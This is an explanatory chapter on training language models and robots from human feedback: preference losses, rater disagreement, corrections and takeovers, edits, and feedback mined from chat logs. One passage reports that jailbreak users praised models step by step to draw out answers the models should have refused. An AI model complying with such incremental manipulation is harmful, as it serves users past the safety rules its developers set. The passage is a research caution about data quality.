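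Every quantity here is a probability that the policy or its starting version assigns to an answer already in the dataset. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. To express a reward gap of 1, the policy has to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making each token in a 100-token answer about 10% more likely is enough to do this.

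In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4, as judge, chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. In a simpler test, on writing positive film reviews, DPO gave better results even when PPO had access to the true reward. This suggests that PPO did worse because of the optimisation, not because of an inaccurate reward model, so better tuning might have closed the gap.

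Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone gave no significant improvement over the starting model. Much of the useful information was apparently in the contrast with the rejected summaries. DPO still depends on which answers are in the dataset. In its basic form, it collects no judgements on the new kinds of answers the policy begins to write during training, which can lead to failures like the one in the Pong experiment.

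### Yes-or-no labels

DPO can't use a thumbs-down on a single draft, because there is no second draft to compare it with. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO, $r = \log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and compares it with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from its starting version overall. The value of an example is

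$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

and training raises its average. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let the developer compensate when one label is much more common than the other. If training raised the probability of a good answer only by moving the whole policy, $z_0$ would rise too and there would be little progress. The update has to find what distinguishes good answers.

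Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing comparisons into separate examples for KTO, labelling each winner good and each loser bad. This removes the information about which answers were paired, yet KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. In one test, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. KTO still beat DPO on a 7-billion-weight model after the team discarded 90% of the good examples.

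Splitting comparisons may overstate how well the method works, because real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't come in balanced pairs. The team therefore also kept only one answer per request from a set of volunteer-written conversations, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model's answers beat the dataset's own 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full set, a difference within the margin of error.

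One possible explanation for KTO's results is that it largely ignores examples whose label strongly contradicts what the model being trained currently does. Ignoring the mislabelled ones helps, but others may be the corrections the model most needs. For example, if a model is very likely to promise customers refunds in three days, a single thumbs-down on that promise might have very little effect.

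### Comparisons beside automatic checks

For some requests, a program can check the answer by running code against tests or comparing a result with a known solution. The outcome then serves as the reward, without a rater or reward model. Song and colleagues' logic puzzles (2026) are an example. The pass or fail result can also supply the labels for DPO or KTO, since a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem make a pair.

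Comparisons remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or clarity. In the refund email, a program could confirm that the text says "ten working days", if someone had given the developer the right deadline, but it couldn't check whether the apology sounds sincere. The 2026 methods of Asghari and colleagues and of Melikidze and colleagues still rely on comparisons, though models supplied them in both studies. Researchers also apply methods designed for human preferences to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. *MR-Align* (2025), for instance, adapts KTO to make such models more factual.

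### What happens when raters disagree

Suppose the brief refund email is A and the warm one is B, that both give the correct deadline, and that 60% of raters prefer A. The reward model fits this best with a gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

If the starting model was equally likely to write either email and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 58, so the policy writes A about 98% of the time. This happens without any error in the reward model or the optimisation, because the policy is trained to get as much reward as the KL penalty allows, and B always earns less than A.

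A developer may want the policy to always write A, the answer 60% of readers prefer. That policy would match the preference of a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, while one that wrote A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would match it only 52% of the time. And if the 40% who preferred B had misread the emails, the developer wouldn't want the model to reproduce their mistake.

If the 40% have a stable preference of their own, they almost never get the email they would choose. A comparison also doesn't record how much each person cares. The fitted gap would be the same even if the 60% found A only slightly neater and the 40% found it rude.

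A larger $\beta$ spreads the answers more evenly. At 0.5 the policy writes A 69% of the time, and at 1 it writes A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. But the same $\beta$ applies to every other preference the policy learns. If 95% of raters reject an email with the wrong deadline, a policy that was equally likely to write either version before training with $\beta = 1$ would still write the wrong one 5% of the time.

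The majority's choice doesn't always become the more likely answer either. If the starting model wrote B, the minority's choice, 99% of the time, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would still write it about 63% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove the general version of this result for DPO. They also show that KTO with equal weights always moves the odds towards the majority's choice, which corrects this failure but doesn't help the minority.

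The raters are also a small and unusual group. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed OpenAI's guidelines and judged requests from its customers, many of whom came from a waiting list that began with the company's own staff. The raters couldn't see where a customer would use an answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that these raters are the right people to decide.

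"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether its results depended on the particular raters who supplied the data. A second group of raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, which suggests that the results weren't due to individual quirks. But the second group came from the same hiring companies, so the test can't show how people with very different backgrounds would judge the model.

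One proposal is to have several people label each pair, which would at least show where they disagree. By itself, this wouldn't change the outcome. If the developer trains on a 60/40 split, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is still 0.405.

Ouyang and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to the people an answer particularly affects, and Stiennon and colleagues propose hiring raters from those groups. This weighting can change which answer wins. If each of the 40% who prefer B counted twice, B would have 57% of the total weight and the policy would write B about 95% of the time, so the people who prefer A would rarely get it.

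Ouyang and colleagues also suggest a model that takes a group's preferences as part of its input. If the input identified the shop, the assistant could learn to write A for one shop and B for another, and in the best case everyone would get the email they prefer. This requires enough comparisons from each group and a reliable way to tell which group a user belongs to. Neither team tested these proposals, so their papers don't show how much the proposals would help or how much worse they would make the answers for the majority.

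## Corrections, edits and takeovers

If both drafts of the refund email promise three days, choosing between them can't teach the model that the correct figure is ten working days. A correction or a demonstration can. But the person giving a demonstration doesn't see the model's attempt, so the demonstration may cover things the model already gets right.

A complaint responds to a particular attempt but offers no replacement. "The deadline is wrong" is a complaint, and "it should be ten working days" is a correction. Users often write corrections as chat messages, which a developer has to interpret before using them. An edit to a text or a takeover of a robot's controls changes the output or action directly.

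### Why the model's own mistakes matter

Suppose a developer trains a model to drive by imitating an expert. The expert stays near the middle of the road, so the training examples rarely show a car with two wheels on the grass. When the model first drifts onto the grass, it has few or no examples of what to do there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, a problem researchers call compounding error.

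According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), an imitator that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes on average over a task of $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ mistakes, or one at every step.

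This is a worst case, but a simple example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the imitator errs 1% of the time while it is on course and never recovers from its first mistake, so that every later step is wrong as well. The expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)$$

This gives about 0.5 mistakes for 10 steps, 2 for 20 steps and 37 for 100 steps. Doubling the task from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the mistakes, because a longer task has more steps where something can go wrong and more later steps that an error can spoil.

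More demonstrations mostly add more driving in the middle of the road. Ross and colleagues proposed a different way to collect data, called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer trains a first policy on the expert's own runs and then lets that policy drive. The expert records what they would have done in each situation the policy reaches. The developer adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. For the best policy found this way, $\hat\pi$, the guarantee is

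$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $J$ is the total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve across the situations the learners reached. The last term is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, $u$ is 1, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds one mistake plus the constant. If one wrong action can do five steps' worth of damage, it adds five. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, $u$ can reach 100 and the bound is back at 100.

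The first error rate applies to situations the expert visits and the second to situations the learners reach. The learners' situations are more varied, so a simple model that manages 1% error on the expert's may not manage it on theirs. The guarantee also requires a number of collection rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without extra assumptions, no method can avoid quadratic growth on every problem, even if it can question the expert while it learns.

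Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Plain imitation of a human player didn't improve with more laps, because most of the laps were alike. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In a Super Mario game, where a planning program played the expert, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's gain was much smaller in reading handwritten words, where an error affects the next prediction only slightly. It raised character accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

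Compounding error may not explain all of DAgger's success. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) acknowledges that methods like DAgger have beaten plain imitation in many experiments, but suggests that some of the benefit may be unrelated to the length of the task. For example, collecting data from the model's own runs could help it form a better internal representation of the task.

Researchers have also applied this approach to language models that carry out long tasks, where an early mistake stays in the text the model reads at every later step. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) let a weaker model begin a programming task and then handed it to a stronger one at a random point. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixed turns from a weaker and a stronger model, and its agent with 4 billion weights solved 27.3% of a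 set of software tasks, more than published systems with 8 billion weights. In both studies the expert was a model. A human expert would have to read a long history before correcting each step.

### Taking over from a robot

In DAgger's original form, the expert comments on every step while the learner keeps control. With a robot arm, taking the controls is easier than commenting on every step. In a variant called human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person watches the robot, takes over when it does badly and then hands control back. The recording of each takeover is a demonstration that starts from a bad situation the robot got into.

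*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. For most tasks, the team recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations. They also trained a classifier to recognise success from camera images and used its output as the reward. The robot then practised while a person stood by to take over with a 3D mouse. Each training batch drew half its examples from a store of human data and half from a store of practice data. The team put takeovers in both stores and the robot's own actions only in the second, which gave corrections more weight in training.

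After training with HIL-SERL for 1 to 2.5 hours on most tasks, and six hours on one, the robot succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. The tasks included pushing a memory card into its slot and fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms. A policy that imitated the human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. This baseline had only demonstrations for two of the tasks, and it averaged 54.2% on the ten where it also had corrections from human takeovers. Since the team gave both methods a similar number of corrections on those ten, most of the gap must come from how each method used the corrections in training. HIL-SERL could also learn from its own successes and failures. It finished tasks in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation.

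To see what the corrections contributed, the team removed them on three tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20. The success rate fell from 100% to 48% for the memory card and from 100% to 0% for the dashboard. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a movement so quick that a person can hardly correct it midway. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that finish the task. Training then overestimates how promising the robot's position was, because the success came from the person.

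$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applied takeovers to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot attempted a task many times, an operator took over during some of the attempts, and people marked which attempts succeeded. A second model learned from these records to predict how far the robot was from finishing. The team used these predictions to label the robot's own actions good or bad, and labelled every human correction good. They trained the policy on all the actions with their labels, then prompted it only for good actions.

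Each of two rounds of cardboard box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original rate after the second. These figures don't separate the effect of the takeovers from that of the unaided practice. Without any takeovers, the same method raised output by 50% on folding T-shirts and shorts. It also trained a policy to stop folding a shirt with the collar facing down, again without takeovers, and reached 97% success.

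Amin and colleagues don't expect corrections alone to be enough. Takeovers interrupt the robot, operators vary in quality, and speed is hard to teach this way. They use takeovers to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, and leave smaller improvements to practice. Results from *PathTime-VLA* (2026) fit this division. A robot trained on demonstrations and corrections succeeded in 57 of 60 trials. Further training on outcomes raised that only to 58, but made the robot considerably faster on all three tasks.

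The weight that training gives to corrections also matters. *DexHiL* (2026) trained a robot hand with and without extra weight on takeovers. The weighted version pulled out a tissue in 95% of 20 trials and the unweighted one in 80%, a difference of three trials that could be chance. The weighted version grasped a soft toy in 65% of trials, compared with 20% for the unweighted one and 35% for a policy trained without any takeovers. Adding corrections to a large dataset without giving them extra weight may achieve very little.

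But training on corrections alone can make a policy worse. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a robot that succeeded only 24% of the time at a long, delicate task after ordinary fine-tuning. It seemed to have learned the task but couldn't make the small adjustments, so the team collected takeovers in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours. They had recorded the original demonstrations inside a cage and the takeovers outside one. A policy trained only on the takeover segments could pick up on this irrelevant difference, and its performance dropped. The team therefore kept each full run, including the parts the robot had done by itself.

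### Adding a reason to a takeover

If an operator steers a robot's arm around a glass, the recording doesn't show whether she was avoiding that glass, all fragile objects or that corner of the table. *OopsieRecover* (2026) also records the operator's spoken reason for taking over. A model uses the scene, the takeover and the comment to propose a rule that explains why she intervened. The rule then guides the robot whenever the same condition arises. The system needed only five to eight corrections per task.

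Sometimes a person can correct a robot with one sentence instead of taking over. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) had a person watch a robot fail and write a sentence about what went wrong. A language model converted the sentence into a small push with a direction, size and time window, and the system added that push to the robot's movements without changing its weights. One push can fix a consistent error in aim, but it can't supply a skill the robot lacks. In simulation, this method rescued 65 of 139 failures in familiar settings but only 33 of 328 in unfamiliar ones. On a real robot whose base the team had moved, success at picking up and placing a familiar object rose from 10 to 30 out of 30, while success on two longer tasks stayed at zero.

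Kwon and colleagues also asked an AI model to watch the same failures and write the same kind of correction. The model's corrections fixed none of the failures in up to ten attempts. They conclude that the human corrections were valuable because of the person's sense of how far to move and when. But they used only a simple prompt, so a more carefully instructed model might do better.

### Two ways to train on an edit

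When the shop worker changes "three days" to "ten working days", the developer gets two texts, the model's draft $y$ and the worker's version $y'$. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to use them. The developer can fine-tune the model on $y'$ as an example of a good answer, or treat the edit as evidence that $y'$ is preferred to $y$ and train on the pair with DPO.

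Fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the edited email, including sentences the worker never looked at. The comparison mostly ignores them. DPO depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two texts, and everything before the first changed token $s$ is identical in both, so it cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t \ge s} \log \pi(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t}) - \sum_{t \ge s} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

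The words after the edit may also be the same, but they follow different text, so their probabilities can differ slightly. Most of the update therefore falls on the deadline. However, DPO only trains the model to widen the gap in likelihood between the two versions, so the model can learn to make "three days" less likely without making "ten working days" likely enough to appear.

A pair made from an edit also differs from the usual kind because the model wrote only one of the two texts. The model might almost never have produced the person's version, so it can learn something from the edit that it couldn't learn from a choice between its own drafts.

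A developer can use both methods in turn. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) used answers revised in several steps, each addressing one highlighted passage. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on the final versions and then trained it on pairs of earlier and later versions. Even pairs that differed by a single revision gave better results than ordinary comparisons between two answers. The test wasn't quite equal, because the ordinary comparisons had no final versions, so the model trained on them didn't get the initial fine-tuning.

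### Inferring a lasting preference

Both methods change weights that many users share. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) left the weights unchanged in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. In their framework, PRELUDE, a language model compares a draft with the user's edited version and writes down a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". For each new request, their method, CIPHER, looks up the preferences it inferred for the most similar past documents, combines them and adds the result to the model's instructions. If the user hardly changes the draft, CIPHER keeps the preference it used for that draft.

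The team tested this on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document, and the team counted the tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced. Without learning, the user changed about 241 tokens per summary and 156 per email. The best version of CIPHER cut these to 165 and 42, reductions of about 31% and 73%. When the model was given the true preference, the figures were 33 and 9, so CIPHER's inferences were often wrong or incomplete.

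Inferring one general preference from all the edits worked badly. On summaries, it led to more editing than not learning from the edits, because a style that suits a news story for children is wrong for notes on an encyclopedia article.

The evidence from people is thin. Seven acquaintances of the team compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs most of them preferred CIPHER's summary to the strongest alternative's. Three people edited summaries to fit a preference the team had given them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the model was given the preference. No one tested whether CIPHER could work out these people's own preferences.

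### Why finished code made poor training data

GitHub, which hosts software projects, describes a similar problem in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*. Its coding assistant, Copilot, has a feature that predicts the next change a programmer will want to make. The company first trained a model for this feature on pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review, because each one records exactly what somebody changed. The resulting model tended not to change unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than a general language model with no such training.

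A pull request shows the code the author settled on, but not the order of the changes or the abandoned attempts. It also contains almost no examples of moments when the model should suggest nothing. Like the imitator in the racing game, the model had to work in messier situations than the ones it had learned from. GitHub replaced the data with recordings of staff volunteers editing code. A smaller, carefully selected set of recordings produced better models than a larger, less selective one, and training on it gave GitHub its first model that beat the general ones.

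Imitating good edits still didn't teach the model what a bad suggestion looks like, so the company added reinforcement learning with a large AI model as the judge. Its A/B tests compared each later release with the version then in use:

| Change in | April | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |
| Acceptance rate | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
| Hide rate | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |

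The acceptance rate can rise without programmers accepting more suggestions. If GitHub calculates the rate per suggestion shown and these are relative changes, total acceptances rose by about 30% in April, stayed level in May and fell by about 4% in November. The later releases mainly removed suggestions that people didn't want, which is still useful because each one interrupts the programmer. GitHub changed the instructions and the underlying model along with the data, so the table doesn't show what any one change contributed.

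### Partial, personal and mistaken corrections

Suppose the shop worker fixes the deadline but misses that the draft calls the kettle a toaster, which is easy to do when editing someone else's text. Her edit is still a correction, because it improves the draft. But fine-tuning on her version would teach the model to write "toaster" as well as "ten working days". Training on a comparison of the two versions is safer, because the error is in both and has little effect on the difference between them.

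The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Changing "three days" to "ten working days" replaces one word and adds another. CIPHER could treat the draft as fine and never record the new deadline, yet it would analyze a long rewrite of the greeting.

That greeting might suit only one reader. If the worker changes "Dear Mr Ahmed" to "Hi Sam!" because she has known this customer for years, her correction shouldn't become a general rule. CIPHER matches preferences to similar documents, which helps when the text shows the difference, as it did in Gao and colleagues' test, where the hidden preference depended on the type of document. But a refund request doesn't show that the worker and the customer know each other. If many workers make the same change for many customers, it is more likely to be a general rule. Even then, no default may suit everyone. Some programmers told GitHub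 that its suggestions appeared too readily, while others wanted them sooner and more often.

The worker may instead be wrong, as when the draft says ten working days and she changes it to three because she remembers an old rule. A mistaken correction can introduce an error that the model would never have made, whereas a mistaken comparison can only favour one of the existing drafts. DAgger does not prevent this, because its guarantee concerns how closely the learner matches the expert, and Amin and colleagues' method labels every human correction good by assumption.

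HIL-SERL is less vulnerable to bad corrections because it also trains on whether the robot succeeded. If a takeover leads to failure, training can lower the value of those actions even though a person chose them. Luo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation to grow as corrections get worse. When a worker edits an email, there is no such test, and the customer may complain only days later, if at all. The developer could check the new deadline against the finance office's rule before training on it, or wait for a second worker to make the same change, though that is good evidence only if she didn't learn the rule from the first.

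## What users write after an answer

In a chat window, the shop worker may never edit the assistant's draft, because typing "it should be ten working days" and waiting for a new version is easier. The developer pays nothing extra for her message, since she writes it to get her own email finished. But she doesn't label the message as feedback, so the developer has to find it among everything else people type and then work out how to train on it.

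### Five types of reply

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback in chat logs into five types. In the refund conversation they might look like this:

| Type | Example | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Tell him when he'll get his money back." | Pair the old answer with the next one, if the next one is better |
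| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, refunds take ten working days." | Fix the answer |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That deadline is wrong." | Mark the answer as bad |
| Asking for clarification | "Is that counting weekends?" | Add what was missing |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | Mark the answer as good |

One member of the team read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with 25 language models. Of the 223 that were in English and inoffensive, 77 contained feedback. The 101 cases of feedback were 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 errors pointed out with a correction, 13 errors pointed out without one, and 9 cases of praise. Users said outright what the answer should have been in fewer than a fifth of the cases.

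A second person annotated some of the same conversations. The two annotators' agreement on whether a message was feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When both saw feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time.

A million conversations are too many to annotate by hand, so the team gave a language model the five definitions and asked it to copy out each piece of feedback and name its type. A script then removed any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages. The model returned 134 passages from the hand-annotated conversations, but the annotator had marked only 58 of them as feedback. It missed over 40% of the feedback the annotator had found. It gave the right type for only 38 of the 58 passages, although it never mistook praise for a complaint.

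Some of the extractor's errors were debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, got a general description, and then asked whether he could make one on his own computer. The extractor labeled this a request for clarification, while the annotator labeled it a new request.

The definitions were essential. When the team asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693, and none matched the annotations. Many were opening requests, which can't be feedback because they come before any answer.

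With the definitions restored, the extractor found 173,859 pieces of feedback in the full collection. The team fine-tuned three pretrained models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the results to the original versions in 69% to 81.5% of cases. But the original models had not yet been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would have helped. The praise itself seems to have added rather little. GPT-4 rated the largest model better than its original version 78% of the time after fine-tuning on praised answers, and 75% of the time after fine-tuning on randomly chosen ones.

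### How often users give feedback, and what they praise

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated every user message after the first in 108 conversations. They took 74 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users mostly came to a website to test and compare models. The other 34 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of a free ChatGPT service agreed to share. The table shows how many messages at each turn contained feedback.

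| User's turn | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The LMSYS figures are too high to describe users in general, because the team reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. And people who get a good first answer may leave, so longer conversations probably contain a higher proportion of bad answers.

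Other counts of the same WildChat logs are much lower. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labelled 26.5% of all user messages as renewed attempts with feedback, a share that rose to 83% after the fifth turn. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8% of conversations with more than one turn. The figures probably differ mostly because the teams counted different things. For example, "Could you label the y-axis?" may be a complaint that the label was missing, or just the next step in making a plot.

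All these teams agree that praise is rare. It made up 1.25% of user messages in Jin and colleagues' count, and the extractor that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used found about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. This isn't surprising, because a complaint may get the user a better answer and praise won't.

The praise that users do write can be a bad guide to which answers are good. Liu and colleagues scored requests with an automatic toxicity measure and found that, in both collections, those that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they found users thanking the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), and the users praised each step to encourage the next. A developer who rewards every praised answer would reward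 these too, along with answers that users praised out of politeness.

Complaints don't seem to come mainly from users whose requests the model refused. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both collections and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. For these reasons, Liu and colleagues focused on complaints in most of their training experiments.

They also tried to improve the extraction by adding examples to the instructions. When GPT-4o-mini read whole conversations, 61.1% of the messages it marked as feedback actually were feedback, and it found 35.9% of all the feedback. The team had annotated more than 80% of the follow-up messages in these conversations as feedback, so marking every one would apparently have done better on both measures.

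### Turning a complaint into a comparison

A complaint shows that one answer was bad, but methods such as DPO also need a better answer to compare it with. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 write one. GPT-4 first summarised what the user wanted, based on the complaint, for example "concise and direct answers". It then answered the original request with this summary in its instructions. Each pair consisted of this new answer, marked as preferred, and the one the user had complained about, marked as rejected. Since some users wanted explicit content, the team also told GPT-4 to keep the new answer safe. This produced 20,281 pairs.

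Training on these pairs raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model and adjusts for length. But Phi 3 was also learning to write like GPT-4, a much stronger model. To separate the two effects, the team trained Phi 3 on GPT-4's answers to ordinary requests, without user feedback, and it scored 32.5%. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher without user feedback (40.6%) than with it (39.4%).

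The user feedback made a clearer difference when Qwen 2 wrote both answers in each pair, so it had no stronger model to imitate. Trained this way, it scored 42.6%, compared with 38.3% for a version trained on GPT-4's choices among Qwen 2's answers to ordinary requests.

Shi and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 compared two answers without being told what the user had asked for, it often chose the one written without that information. When they gave it the summary of the user's wishes as a checklist, it chose the tailored answer in over 70% of the pairs that GPT-4 had written. This test is a little circular, because the same summary had guided the writing. Still, a judge who hasn't been told what the user wanted may not recognise an answer that provides it.

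### Reading the same answer with hindsight

A language model can misread the user during either extraction or rewriting. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* proposes a method that needs neither step. It relies on the common observation that a chat model can often produce a better answer right after a user complains. The complaint must therefore change the probabilities the model computes, and the developer can train on that change.

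For each exchange, the developer needs the conversation so far ($x$), the model's answer ($y$), and the user's next message ($o$). The method then has four steps.

1. Compute the probability that the model gives to each token of $y$ when it has only $x$ as input.
2. Add $o$ to the input, with a note that this is a future user message which should guide the answer, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new answer at this stage.
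3. For each token, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

4. Update the weights so that tokens with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ become less likely, in proportion to its size. During the update, the probabilities from step 2 stay fixed as the target.

Distillation means training a model to match another model's probabilities. Here the same model produces both sets of probabilities, one with the user's follow-up message and one without, so the team calls this self-distillation. After training, the model should answer more as it would have if it had seen that message in advance.

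In one of the team's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose that, before this reply, the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.80 and then gave the comma a probability of 0.60. With the reply in its input, these become 0.90 and 0.03. The training signals are

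$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.80} \approx 0.12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.03}{0.60} \approx -3.0$$

The update makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely. The probability that the comma loses goes to other tokens, and most of it goes to stopping after "YES" if that was the model's next most likely choice. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would not have distinguished the acceptable first word from the unwanted rest.

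The method also handles irrelevant messages without a separate filter. In the team's examples of a user changing the subject, such as asking for 27 times 4 after receiving an email draft, the log-ratios were close to zero, so training on them would change almost nothing. When the user instead asked for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative log-ratios.

A complaint can improve the model's weights only if the model would give a better answer after reading it. New facts are also hard to teach this way. After a user writes "it should be ten working days", a full comparison of the two sets of probabilities would lower the probability of "three" and raise that of "ten". For simplicity, the team used an approximation that uses only one sampled token per position. It directly raises the probability of "ten" only when the model samples that word, which it will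 rarely do if it has never seen the shop's rule.

The team trained four models on 14,000 conversations (about 50,000 exchanges) from the set Shi and colleagues had selected. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The hard prompts are mathematics and coding requests from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and MMLU-Pro is a set of knowledge questions.

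| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B (fine-tuned) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B (after DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

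Qwen3-8B improved on everything, and the two Olmo models improved slightly or stayed level. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, made the largest gain in the table but also had the only decline of more than 0.1 points, on hard prompts. The team suspects that smaller models interpret users' messages less reliably, which makes the signal less stable.

The gains didn't come from copying the answers in the logs. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on those answers halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9, because many of them came from older and weaker models. The selection of conversations mattered somewhat. With the selected conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 1.5 on hard prompts. With 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it gained 1.4 on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on hard prompts.

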